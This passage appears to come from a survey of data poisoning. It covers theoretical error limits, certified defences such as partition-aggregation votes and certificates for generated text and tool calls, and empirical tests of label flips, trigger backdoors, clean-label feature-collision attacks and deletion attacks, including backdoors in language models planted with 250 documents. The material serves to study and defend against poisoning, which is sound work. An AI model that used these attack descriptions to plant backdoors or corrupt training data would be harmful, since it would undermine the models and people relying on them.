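The extra half comes from deletion. Suppose the clean dataset holds 300 of the supplier's invoices, 300 copies of a club's newsletter, and 9,400 other messages spread thinly over thousands of kinds. The adversary replaces nearly all the newsletters with 300 wrongly labelled invoices. The learner can then only guess about the invoices, which adds 1.5 percentage points to its error rate. The few remaining newsletters all have the wrong label, but they look like any other rare kind of message, so the learner cannot tell that they are mislabelled. It gets the newsletters wrong too, which adds another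 3 points.

Blanc also gives an algorithm that matches this limit. Its mistakes on the records the adversary left alone make up at most $\eta/2$ of the original dataset. In the worst case it is also wrong about every record the adversary removed, which adds $\eta$.

A learner given the true frequency of each kind of message would detect that newsletters are missing. Blanc proves that such a learner can get its error down to $\eta$. A large enough sample of untampered messages, even without labels, can replace a full description of the distribution. This could help a defender who can collect trustworthy inputs but can't afford to label them all.

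These are the best guarantees that any learner can approach, with the figures for 3% corruption:

| Adversary | Fixed rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | $\eta/(1-\eta)$: 3.1% | $\frac12\eta/(1-\eta)$: 1.5% |
| Nasty noise | $2\eta$: 6% | $1.5\eta$: 4.5% |
| Nasty noise, true distribution of inputs known | $2\eta$: 6% | $\eta$: 3% |
| Nasty noise, labels only | $2\eta$: 6% | $\eta$: 3% |

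The disadvantage of fixed rules depends on inputs that recur often in the data, like identical copies of an invoice. Blanc shows how to convert a randomised rule into a fixed one with about the same error when no single input is common.

### Whether anyone could run these algorithms

Blanc's results assume that the correct rule belongs to a known set with a finite VC dimension $d$. To get within $\gamma$ of the $1.5\eta$ limit, the learner needs a reasonable number of examples, proportional to $d/\gamma^2$. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. The algorithm is fast only if it has a fast subroutine for finding the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on a given dataset, and for many sets of rules nobody has one. The algorithm that reaches $\eta$ when the distribution is known has no fast version even with such a subroutine.

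The difficulty appears even with simple rules, such as those that require certain words to be present and others absent. Kearns and Li showed that a fast algorithm that outputs such a rule and tolerates nearly as much noise as possible would also improve on the known approximate solutions to set cover, a classic optimisation problem.

Fast algorithms exist under stronger assumptions. Shen analyses one for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. It tolerates malicious noise at a rate proportional to the target error, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. But the clean inputs must follow an "isotropic log-concave" distribution, a family that includes the bell curve. Without any such assumption, Kearns and Li's general method tolerates only a rate proportional to the target error divided by the number of features, which is very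 little for a filter with thousands of words as features. Neither guarantee extends to neural networks as developers train them, because there is no general proof that training finds the best-fitting network.

A separate question is whether a fast defence against malicious noise also provides one against nasty noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that it does if the defence works for every distribution of inputs. They convert a fast learner with error $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise into one with an error of about

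$$\varepsilon(1-\eta)+\eta$$

under nasty noise. At 3% corruption, an error of 3.1% becomes 6%.

The answer changes if the defence only has to work for one known distribution. For any number $r$, however large, there is a learning problem that a fast algorithm can solve accurately with malicious noise at some rate $\eta$, but on which no fast algorithm can get even 51% of answers right with nasty noise at a rate of $\eta/r$. This result assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most cryptographers believe they do. The learning problems in the proof are artificial, so real data may never show such a gap. Still, if a defence tuned to one kind of data resists added records, a tester can't assume it will also resist deletion.

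Blanc and colleagues also show that the gap is small for algorithms whose result never changes when the same input is added twice with opposite labels. A fast learner of this type that withstands malicious noise at rate $\eta$ can be turned into one that withstands nasty noise at just under $\eta/2$. Many simple statistical methods have this property, since the two records cancel out in their averages.

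### Claims that no defence can live up to

Suppose a vendor says its filter guarantees 99% accuracy on any kind of mail when an adversary controls 3% of the training data. This can't be true if the filter learns only from that data, because even a randomised rule facing malicious noise can't guarantee more than about 98.5%. A fixed rule could guarantee 95% under malicious noise, where the ceiling is 96.9%, but not under nasty noise, where the ceiling is 94%. An accuracy guarantee therefore means little unless the vendor also says whether the adversary can remove or alter other people's records.

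A defence can still reach a measured accuracy of 99% at the same budget without contradicting the theorem. The limits concern the worst distribution and the worst attack, and a particular dataset may contain no large group of messages whose labels the adversary can put in doubt. However, such a result can't support a general guarantee.

A defence can also overcome the limits by using information from outside the tampered dataset. A verified label for a single invoice would let the learner determine which of the two worlds it is in, and so would a reliable record of who submitted each message. When a defence appears to overcome the limits, the tester should find out what outside information it uses and whether the adversary could tamper with that too.

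Some systems can tolerate much less noise. Kearns and Li considered learners that train on only one class, such as a spam filter that learns only from good mail. For rules that require some of $n$ words to be present or absent, such a learner can't tolerate a noise rate of $\varepsilon/(n-1)$ or more. With 100 words and a target error of 3.1%, the limit is about 0.03%, roughly a hundredth of the limit for learners that see both classes.

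### Why backdoors slip past these bounds

These limits and guarantees all concern the average error on ordinary inputs. Suppose a spam filter has a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one ordinary message in a million. Even if the filter misclassifies every message containing the trigger, this adds only 0.0001% to its error, so the filter can satisfy a guarantee of 4.5%, or even 0.01%, while the backdoor works every time. Kearns and Li note that a learner may in effect ignore very unlikely examples, since they "contribute a negligible amount of error". This makes sense if future inputs come from the same source as the clean training data, but a spammer with a backdoor breaks that assumption by putting the trigger into every message.

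For the 250 tampered documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, $1.5\eta$ would be only 0.00024%. The comparison is loose because a language model isn't a two-way classifier, but an average error of that size would be undetectable in any ordinary test, and the backdoor still worked. The theorems are about average damage, while Souly and colleagues measured behaviour on inputs with the trigger. This difference helps to explain why the limits in this section depend on the share of tampered records, even though the number of tampered records determined whether that attack worked.

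Bounds for attacks on a single input are much worse than those for average error. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who sees both the training set and the test input before tampering. Earlier work showed that if some rule in the learner's set is always right, the best achievable error against such an adversary is of the order of $d\eta$. For example, if there are 100 equally common kinds of message, each with its own label to learn, only 1% of the records concern the target's kind. An adversary who can tamper with 0.1% of the dataset can therefore tamper with a tenth of those records. With $d=100$ and $\eta=0.1\%$, $d\eta$ is 10%, whereas the limit on average error is about 0.15%.

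Chornomaz and colleagues prove that, when no rule is always right, the lowest achievable error exceeds what is unavoidable without tampering by an amount of the order of $\sqrt{d\eta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 32% in the same example. Only randomised learners can achieve this, because an adversary can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%. For example, suppose messages are equally likely to be spam or good, and a learner predicts whichever label is more common among 10,000 past cases. The majority is usually so narrow that an adversary who changes 100 records can make the prediction wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

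Even these bounds don't cover backdoors, because the target is still a randomly chosen ordinary input. A message with a trigger may never appear in ordinary mail, so protecting it requires a guarantee for that particular prediction.

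## Certificates for particular predictions

A certificate is a proof that a particular prediction would stay the same if anyone changed up to $r$ training records in any way the stated rules allow. The number $r$ is called the certified radius. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) produced the first such certificates for data poisoning in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. They recommend certificates for decisions such as loans and parole, where high average accuracy doesn't help a person whose case is decided wrongly.

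A defender usually has only the dataset as it arrived, but if it differs from the clean one by at most $r$ records, the certificate guarantees that the clean one would have led to the same prediction. That prediction can still be wrong. For example, a model that answers "cat" to every picture has an unlimited radius, but with ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time.

Certified accuracy takes both into account:

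$$\text{certified accuracy at budget } r=\frac{\text{test cases answered correctly with a radius of at least } r}{\text{all test cases}}$$

Researchers plot this as a curve against the budget. The following points come from Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, for a defence with 50 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images:

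| Records inserted or deleted | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 70.15% | 67.85% | 63.15% | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |

The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when the budget is zero and never rises as the budget grows. The median certified radius is the largest budget at which the curve is still at 50% or more.

An adversary with ten records may be unable to push accuracy as low as 46.44%, because the proof may be too cautious and the adversary may need a different ten records for each photograph. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the budget is enough to change either of two test answers but not both, so the curve shows 0% although accuracy can't fall below 50%. For a budget of one record, they also calculated the accuracy guaranteed over the whole test set, which was 68.79%, slightly above the 67.85% in the table.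 They call only this second figure "certified accuracy", so a reader has to check which of the two a paper reports.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

The defence in that table is Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020). The defender computes a whole-number hash of each training record, divides it by $k$, and uses the remainder to assign the record to one of $k$ parts. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. The defender then trains a separate model on each part. All $k$ models vote on each new input, and if two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

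The proof holds only if every part that the adversary hasn't touched produces exactly the same model as before, so the hash may depend only on the record itself. If the defender dealt out records in order of arrival, a single insertion at the front would move all the others to different parts. The defender must also sort the records within each part and fix the random seed. Levine and Feizi noticed that the training code they had adopted rescaled images using averages over the whole dataset, and they changed it to use each part's own averages, because with a shared average one record could influence every model. The hash doesn't have to be secret, because the proof already assumes that the adversary can choose which parts to hit.

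Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for a rival $c'$. Inserting or deleting one record changes one part, and therefore at most one model and one vote. The worst case is a vote that moves from $c$ to $c'$, which reduces the lead by two. After $r$ changes the lead is still at least

$$n_c-n_{c'}-2r$$

If $c$ comes first in the list, it wins ties and needs a lead of at least 0. If $c'$ comes first, $c$ needs a lead of at least 1. Let $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ be 1 if the rival comes first and 0 otherwise. The prediction is safe if, for every rival,

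$$2r\le n_c-n_{c'}-\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$$

The certified radius is the largest whole number that satisfies this:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

This argument does not depend on how the models learn or what the tampered records contain, so it applies to deep neural networks as well as simple classifiers.

Suppose that 50 models classify a photograph, and 34 vote "cat", 12 vote "dog" and 4 vote for other classes. If "cat" comes before "dog" in the list of classes, it wins ties, so the radius is $22/2=11$. Eleven changes could bring the vote to 23–23, which "cat" would still win, but a twelfth could make it 22–24. If "dog" came first, it would win at 23–23, so the radius would be 10. The four other votes are less useful to the adversary, because moving one of them to "dog" reduces the lead by one instead of two.

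Altering a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may have a different hash and land in another part, so two models can change. A radius of 11 therefore covers only five altered records.

Levine and Feizi have a second version for an adversary who can only flip labels. It sorts the inputs without looking at their labels and deals them out to the parts in turn. A record then stays in the same part even if its label changes, so each flip affects only one vote and the 34–12 result withstands 11 flips. If the assignment depended on labels, a flip could move a record and affect two models. Because the adversary can't change the inputs, the models can also share them. One network first learns general visual features from all the images without labels, and each of the $k$ models then needs only its own part's labels to connect those features to classes.

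### Results in 2020

Levine and Feizi tested both versions on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes).

| Dataset | Parts | Median radius, insertions and deletions | Accuracy without tampering | Median radius, label flips | Accuracy without tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 485 | 95.62% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 645 | 93.90% |
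| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 25 | 90.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 124 | 90.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 392 | 89.02% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 25 | 97.09% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 50 | 96.76% |
| GTSRB | 200 | – | – | 99 | 96.34% |
| GTSRB | 400 | – | – | 176 | 95.80% |

The best median radius against insertions and deletions is 0.85% of the training set for digits but only 0.018% for photographs. No radius can exceed half the number of parts ($k/2$), so a large radius requires many parts, which leaves each model little training data. This hardly matters for digits, where the vote over 3,000 parts was right 93.36% of the time, although each model saw only about 20 digits and was right 49.54% of the time on its own. It matters more for photographs, where the vote over 1,000 parts was right less than half the time, so no median radius exists. Splitting the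 traffic signs into 100 parts leaves each model about nine images per class.

Training takes fairly little computation because each model sees so little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took roughly 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and the 3,000 MNIST models took about 13 hours. After training, every prediction still requires running all $k$ models.

The largest certified share of tampered data comes from an easier task, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. Levine and Feizi first sorted the images into two clusters without using the labels, then used the labels only to decide which cluster was which digit. This method was right 95.5% of the time, and every correct answer withstood 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, or 45.8%. The limits on all learners don't rule this out, because they concern the worst possible data, and here the untampered images mostly separate the two digits without any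 labels.

### Noise, shared records and bounds on training

Rosenfeld and colleagues had obtained their certificates from noise. In their method, randomised smoothing, one imagines training a classifier many times on the same data, flipping each label with probability $q$ each time, and letting all the classifiers vote. A few deliberate flips make little difference to such a noisy collection of datasets, so they can't overturn a lopsided vote. If there are two classes and the winner gets a share $p$ of the votes, the prediction withstands $r$ flips as long as

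$$r\le\frac{\log\left(4p(1-p)\right)}{2(1-2q)\log\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)}$$

A vote of 99% certifies 19 flips when $q=0.4$ and none when $q=0.1$. But more noise also makes the classifiers worse and the vote closer, so the defender has to compromise. A second formula, which takes more work to compute, certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these classifiers by using linear ones, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, and calculating a bound on the vote directly. The certificate therefore has no sampling error. On CIFAR-10 the certified accuracy stayed at 50% up to 175 flips, less than half the number Levine and Feizi later reached. On a set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, flipping at most 23 training labels per test picture could change an undefended model's answer on more than 99% of test pictures, while the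 smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of flips.

Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation improves on Deep Partition Aggregation by using each record to train several models. It splits the data into $kd$ parts and gives each part to $d$ of $kd$ models, so each model is still trained on about $1/k$ of the data. A tampered record now reaches $d$ models, but there are also $d$ times as many votes. Some of the $d$ models will already vote for the rival class, and the adversary gains nothing by corrupting those, whereas the older proof had to assume that every tampered record takes a vote from the winner. With $k=50$ and $d=32$, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of ten rose from 46.44% to 50.31%, but this required running 1,600 models instead of 50.

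Abstract Gradient Training, described by Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, needs only one model. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each based on a batch of records. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter and widens them at each step to include every value that the permitted tampering could have produced. If all models within the final limits give the same answer to an input, that answer is certified. Training this way usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

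The limits quickly become too wide, because the method assumes the worst case for every parameter at once, which no real attack could achieve, and the excess builds up from step to step. Useful certificates often require larger batches or shorter training than usual, and they are weaker when there are more than two classes. The budget also applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. Sosnin and colleagues took a model trained to detect eye disease in retinal scans and trained it to detect a further disease. They could guarantee that this training improved the model as long as fewer than about 600 of the 3,000 scans of the new disease in each batch had wrong labels. When they compared methods on MNIST with flipped labels, their method never did better than Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach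 to privacy and to the removal of people's data on request.

### Exact certificates in 2026

All these certificates can understate how much tampering a prediction would survive, whereas an exact certificate gives the true limit. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the tampering, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. A general-purpose solver then searches for the most damaging attack and for a proof that none is worse. If the solver runs out of time, its best bound so far is still a valid certificate, but not an exact one.

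The computation takes so long that this method is limited to tiny problems. The models were linear, with at most ten input features, and the training sets had 80 to 320 records. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove which attack was worst within an hour only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. The result holds only for one random seed and one order of the data, and it bounds the number of errors on a test set rather than protecting particular predictions. The method can still be used to measure how loose the bounds from faster methods are. On these small datasets, earlier methods that bound the training process certified an accuracy of 0%.

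Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, question Deep Partition Aggregation's assumption that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. They calculate how many flips each model can withstand, then find the fewest flips an adversary would need to overturn the result. If every model in the 34–12 example needed three flips to change its vote, the adversary would need 36 flips to convert 12 models, and the certified radius would be 35 instead of 11.

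This removes much of the reason for splitting the data so finely. On CIFAR-10, ten parts gave a median radius of 219 flips and 1,000 parts gave 173. For one type of classifier, a single model trained on all the data still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. The 2020 defence, with at most 1,000 parts, could not certify any prediction against more than 500 flips.

The new method doesn't outperform the old one at every budget. Levine and Feizi's median on CIFAR-10 was 392 flips, well above Mohgaonkar and colleagues' 219, even though only Levine and Feizi included wrong answers in the median. The two studies used different classifiers, so the gain from 173 to 219 was measured within one type of model. The calculations for neural networks are exact only at infinite width, an idealisation that real networks approach as they grow wider. For networks of ordinary width,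 Mohgaonkar and colleagues use bounds like those of Abstract Gradient Training.

### Certificates for text and tool calls

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for the tenth token is useless if the adversary can change the third. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) present what they describe as the first certificates for generated text. They fine-tune many copies of a language model on separate parts of a dataset and have the copies vote on each token before generating the next. The radius for a whole passage is the smallest radius of any token in it.

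A certificate for generated text can guarantee stability or validity. Stability means that the text doesn't change at all, which is often stricter than necessary, since "You should" and "To do this" can begin equally good answers. Validity means that the adversary can't produce a particular harmful output. This guarantee is usually harder to break, because the adversary has to get more votes for one chosen token than for any other. In a 34–12 vote, changing 11 or 12 votes could put the runner-up first, depending on how ties are broken, but a token with no votes would need 17 or 18.

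The larger experiment concerned tool calls, the commands a language model uses to make other software act, for example to transfer money. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to get a different valid tool call. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A comparison with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples would be more informative, because it would show how much splitting the data reduces accuracy.

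Training and setting up the 500 copies took under two hours on a single graphics processor, but each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all the copies at once on enough hardware would remove the delay but not the expense. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median number of changes to 163.

The other experiments used human preference data, 20 parts and three models with one to four billion parameters. The basic vote guaranteed an average of about six unchanged tokens against one changed record, and half a token or less against nine. Results for validity were better. Against nine changes, the vote could rule out the first token of a given unwanted answer for 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. This rose to between 93% and 99% when the same nine changes had to be used against a whole batch of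 100 prompts. The higher figures are relevant to an operator concerned with overall damage, and the lower ones to someone worried about a particular prompt, since an adversary may use all nine changes to target it.

### Certified budgets and real attacks

The 249 changes in the tool-call experiment are close in number to the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant backdoors during pretraining, but the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model. If tampered documents had planted a backdoor in that model, every copy could inherit it and vote the same way. The certificate would still be true, because no small change to the fine-tuning data would alter the result.

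If the vote were extended to pretraining, certifying even a unanimous answer against 250 insertions would require at least 500 separately trained models. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, which would leave 520 million for each of the 500. Total training computation need not rise, since each document would still train only one model, but the models would be far weaker and all of them would have to be run for every answer. Smaller datasets have the same problem. In Lelle's experiments, 25 tampered examples among 546 clean ones were enough for a reliable backdoor. Certifying an answer against 25 insertions takes at least 50 models, each trained on about 11 examples.

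Better algorithms can reduce this loss but not eliminate it. If a prediction is certified against 250 deletions, removing any 250 training records would not change it, so it can't depend on a fact that appears in 250 or fewer records. This applies to rare true facts as well as planted false ones. The loss is small for a digit classifier, but much of a language model's value comes from being able to supply uncommon facts.

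A large radius is also no evidence that the data are clean. Suppose that an adversary inserts 250 records into a dataset divided among 50 models, an average of five each, and that five are enough to plant a backdoor in a model. All 50 models then give the adversary's answer to a message containing the trigger, and the formula gives a radius of 25, the highest possible. The certificate is correct, but the adversary inserted ten times as many records as it covers. The defender has to judge how much tampering is plausible from other sources, such as records of who supplied the data.

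A vote protects against backdoors within its radius. The defender can compute the certificate for an incoming message, trigger included. The certificate then guarantees the answer that models trained on clean data would have given to the same message. It doesn't guarantee the answer they would have given without the trigger, so a trigger that also fools clean models will still work. Published curves describe ordinary test inputs, so they don't show how often triggered messages would get a useful radius. Ghitu and Wicker exclude triggered backdoors from their framework.

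A defence can also work against attacks much larger than its certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker tried a published attack that tampers with 10% of the preference data to make a model work a chosen name into its answers. In the worst case, which involved Tesla, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.73% of the time against a vote of 20 models. Their certificates for that vote cover at most nine changed records. An adversary who planned for the vote might do better.

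## Experiments with fixed attacks: flipped labels, altered features and deleted records

Certificates cover only small attack budgets and a limited range of models, so most of the evidence about defences comes from trying attacks on them. The most common test uses fixed attacks, which the tester chooses without regard to the defence. The tester usually takes these attacks from earlier papers and runs them much as described there.

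### Flipped labels

Flipping labels at random is the simplest fixed attack. For *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, the experimenters took 8,000 training images from MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. They gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the images a random wrong label and trained three classical models. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) score each class by adding up weighted pixel values, while a random forest takes a vote among decision trees, in this case 100. The table shows how often each model was right on 2,000 untampered test images:

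| Dataset | Model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| Digits | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Clothing | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
| Clothing | Random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

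The random forest lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, or 15 test images, while logistic regression lost 7 points on the digits. Each figure comes from a single run. On clothing, the SVM scored 0.6 points higher with 20% of the labels flipped than with 10%, so differences of that size probably mean little.

Random forests can resist random label flips because the errors have no common direction, so a vote among many trees can cancel most of them. This resistance may not extend to flips chosen by an attacker, which do more harm. In the experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues on dogs and fish, a few chosen flips could change almost any single prediction. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the training data so that the model approves one particular loan.

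The experimenters also planted backdoors in the same three models. They put a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the corner of some training images and relabelled them as class 0. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in all 18 combinations of dataset, model and tampering rate, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.15 percentage points on digits and 3.3 on clothing. The random forest, which had been the most robust to flipped labels, had a success rate of 100% in five of its six runs. The digits are probably an easy target because the corner of the picture is almost always black, so a model can weight those pixels heavily without making more mistakes on ordinary digits.

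Even the lowest rate, 5%, amounts to 400 images. That is evidently more than this attack needs, so anyone using this set-up to compare defences would have to start with far fewer.

### Altered images with correct labels

A person who looks at the data can easily spot a white square with a false label. Clean-label attacks are harder to spot because they leave the label correct and change the image only slightly. They exploit the way a neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers and uses those numbers to draw boundaries between classes. In a feature collision attack, the adversary picks a target, such as a particular photograph of a plane, and alters photographs of frogs until their numbers nearly match the plane's. The altered photographs should still look like frogs to a person. A model trained to classify them as frogs is then likely to classify the plane as a frog too.

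Other attacks are variations on this idea. Convex polytope and its successor, bullseye polytope, surround the target's description with those of several tampered images. Witches' Brew, also known as gradient matching, chooses images that move the model's parameters in the same direction as training it to misclassify the target would. Clean-label backdoors use training images that contain no noticeable trigger.

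Early papers reported high success rates for such attacks, but Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that the rates depended heavily on the set-up. They repeated the original experiments for four attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 100 trials each, and the attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time. Then they changed one component of the experiments at a time. With more usual training methods, including random flips and crops of the images, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. With a more widely used network, the success rate of the hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to 18%. Three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim's network had a different design from the one the adversary used to prepare the images. Feature collision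 succeeded only 7% of the time when the testers mirrored the target photograph, which suggests that it would rarely work on a physical object seen from a new angle.

Some of the original tests were also narrow. Success varies a great deal between pairs of classes, but the feature collision tests mostly involved passing planes off as frogs, and the convex polytope tests used only ships and frogs. One paper reported just ten trials on CIFAR-10. Some supposedly clean images were so distorted that a cat was no longer recognisable.

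Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore proposed a benchmark that fixes these choices. A reproducible random draw picks the target and the images to alter, so every attack faces the same cases. No colour value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and a backdoor's trigger must be a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. In one version the victim trains a network from scratch, with 500 tampered images among 50,000. In the other, called transfer learning, the victim takes a network already trained on other, clean images and trains only a new last layer, with 25 tampered images among 2,500. The testers try transfer learning both with the network the adversary used and with networks the adversary hasn't seen. These were the success rates on CIFAR-10:

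| Attack | Original experiment, re-created | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26% |

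The drop from the first column to the others can't be attributed to a single cause, because the number of tampered images changes along with the other conditions. No attack was strongest in every test. Witches' Brew did far better than bullseye polytope when the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, bullseye polytope succeeded more often, 44% to 32%. The Tiny ImageNet figures come from only 25 trials per attack, with 11 successes against 8, so the difference could easily be chance.

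The low success rates don't prove that the systems are safe, because researchers had tuned most of these attacks to other conditions, and an adversary who knew the victim's set-up could retune them. With 1% of the data tampered, success rates also changed with dataset size, in no consistent direction, so comparing two attacks tested at 1% on datasets of different sizes doesn't show which is more effective.

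Larger benchmarks have followed. *BackdoorBench* (2024) tests 12 backdoor attacks against 16 defences at five tampering rates, with four models and four datasets, a total of 11,492 evaluations. *BackFed* (2025) provides a common framework for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Its developers had found programming errors and widely different settings in earlier work.

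A shared benchmark doesn't guarantee comparable results, though. *SAGE* followed the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues and used the same limit on colour changes, yet it reports a 75% success rate for Witches' Brew without a defence, compared with 26% in the original. One likely reason is that the attacker in *SAGE* knew the design of the victim's network, whereas the original figure is an average over three designs and the attacker had access to only one of them.

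### Deleted records

Few studies have tested deletion as an attack on a modern model, but statisticians have a method for finding the records whose removal would matter most. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed it in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* to check whether the conclusion of an economic study depends on a few observations. Testing every possible deletion is impractical. There are about a billion ways to drop 4 records out of 400, and testing them all at one second each would take over 33 years.

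The method gives each record $n$ a weight $w_n$, which is 1 if the record is in the dataset and 0 if it isn't, and then treats the weights as if they could vary smoothly. Let $\phi$ be the result of interest, such as an estimated effect. A record's influence score is the rate at which the result changes with that record's weight, starting from the full dataset:

$$\psi_n=\left.\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_n}\right|_{\text{all weights}=1}$$

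Deleting a set of records $S$ lowers their weights from 1 to 0, so the new result is approximately

$$\phi_{\text{without }S}\approx\phi_{\text{all}}-\sum_{n\in S}\psi_n$$

To raise the result as far as possible with $k$ deletions, the tester drops the $k$ records with the most negative scores and repeats the original analysis without them. If the conclusion changes, the weakness is real, however rough the approximation was. If it doesn't, another set of $k$ records might still change it.

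One case is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to loans on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. The scores predicted that dropping one particular household would raise the estimate by 4.95, to 0.40, and rerunning the analysis without it gave 0.4. This change isn't very alarming by itself, because the original estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But removing 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, changed the estimate to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant gain.

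A larger dataset doesn't protect against the deletion of a fixed share. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of records. This quantity settles down to a constant as the dataset grows. If the influence scores follow a bell curve, deleting the worst 1% of the records shifts the estimate by about $0.027\sigma$, whatever the value of $N$. Since the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, the shift amounts to

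$$0.027\sqrt{N}\ \text{standard errors}$$

or 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 records and 27 with a million. Even an overwhelmingly significant result may therefore be within reach of an adversary who can delete 1% of the data.

Broderick and colleagues' method can serve as a deletion attack in a test, although they were thinking of missing data and of populations that differ from the sample, not of adversaries. The tester chooses a result to overturn, such as a credit model's score for one applicant, finds the most damaging set of records within the budget, deletes it and retrains with the defence in place. For comparison, the tester should also delete the same number of records at random.

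In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. The votes are turned into a ranking using the Bradley–Terry statistical model. Deleting 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top-ranked model, which they confirmed by recomputing the ranking. Checking about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer. Rankings from MT-bench, which relies on expert annotators and carefully written questions, were notably more stable. The same check could be useful for reward models, since developers also use the Bradley–Terry model to train these from human preferences. The Arena result doesn't show that reward models are equally fragile, because first place in a ranking is unusually easy to change when the top models are nearly tied.

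Influence scores can miss records that matter only in combination. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with five points and a fitted line. One point has more influence than any other, so a method that picks records one at a time starts with it, but the most damaging set of three doesn't include it. For a regression with one coefficient of interest, $\hat\beta$, the exact effect of deleting a set $S$ is

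$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{\text{without }S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_ir_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}$$

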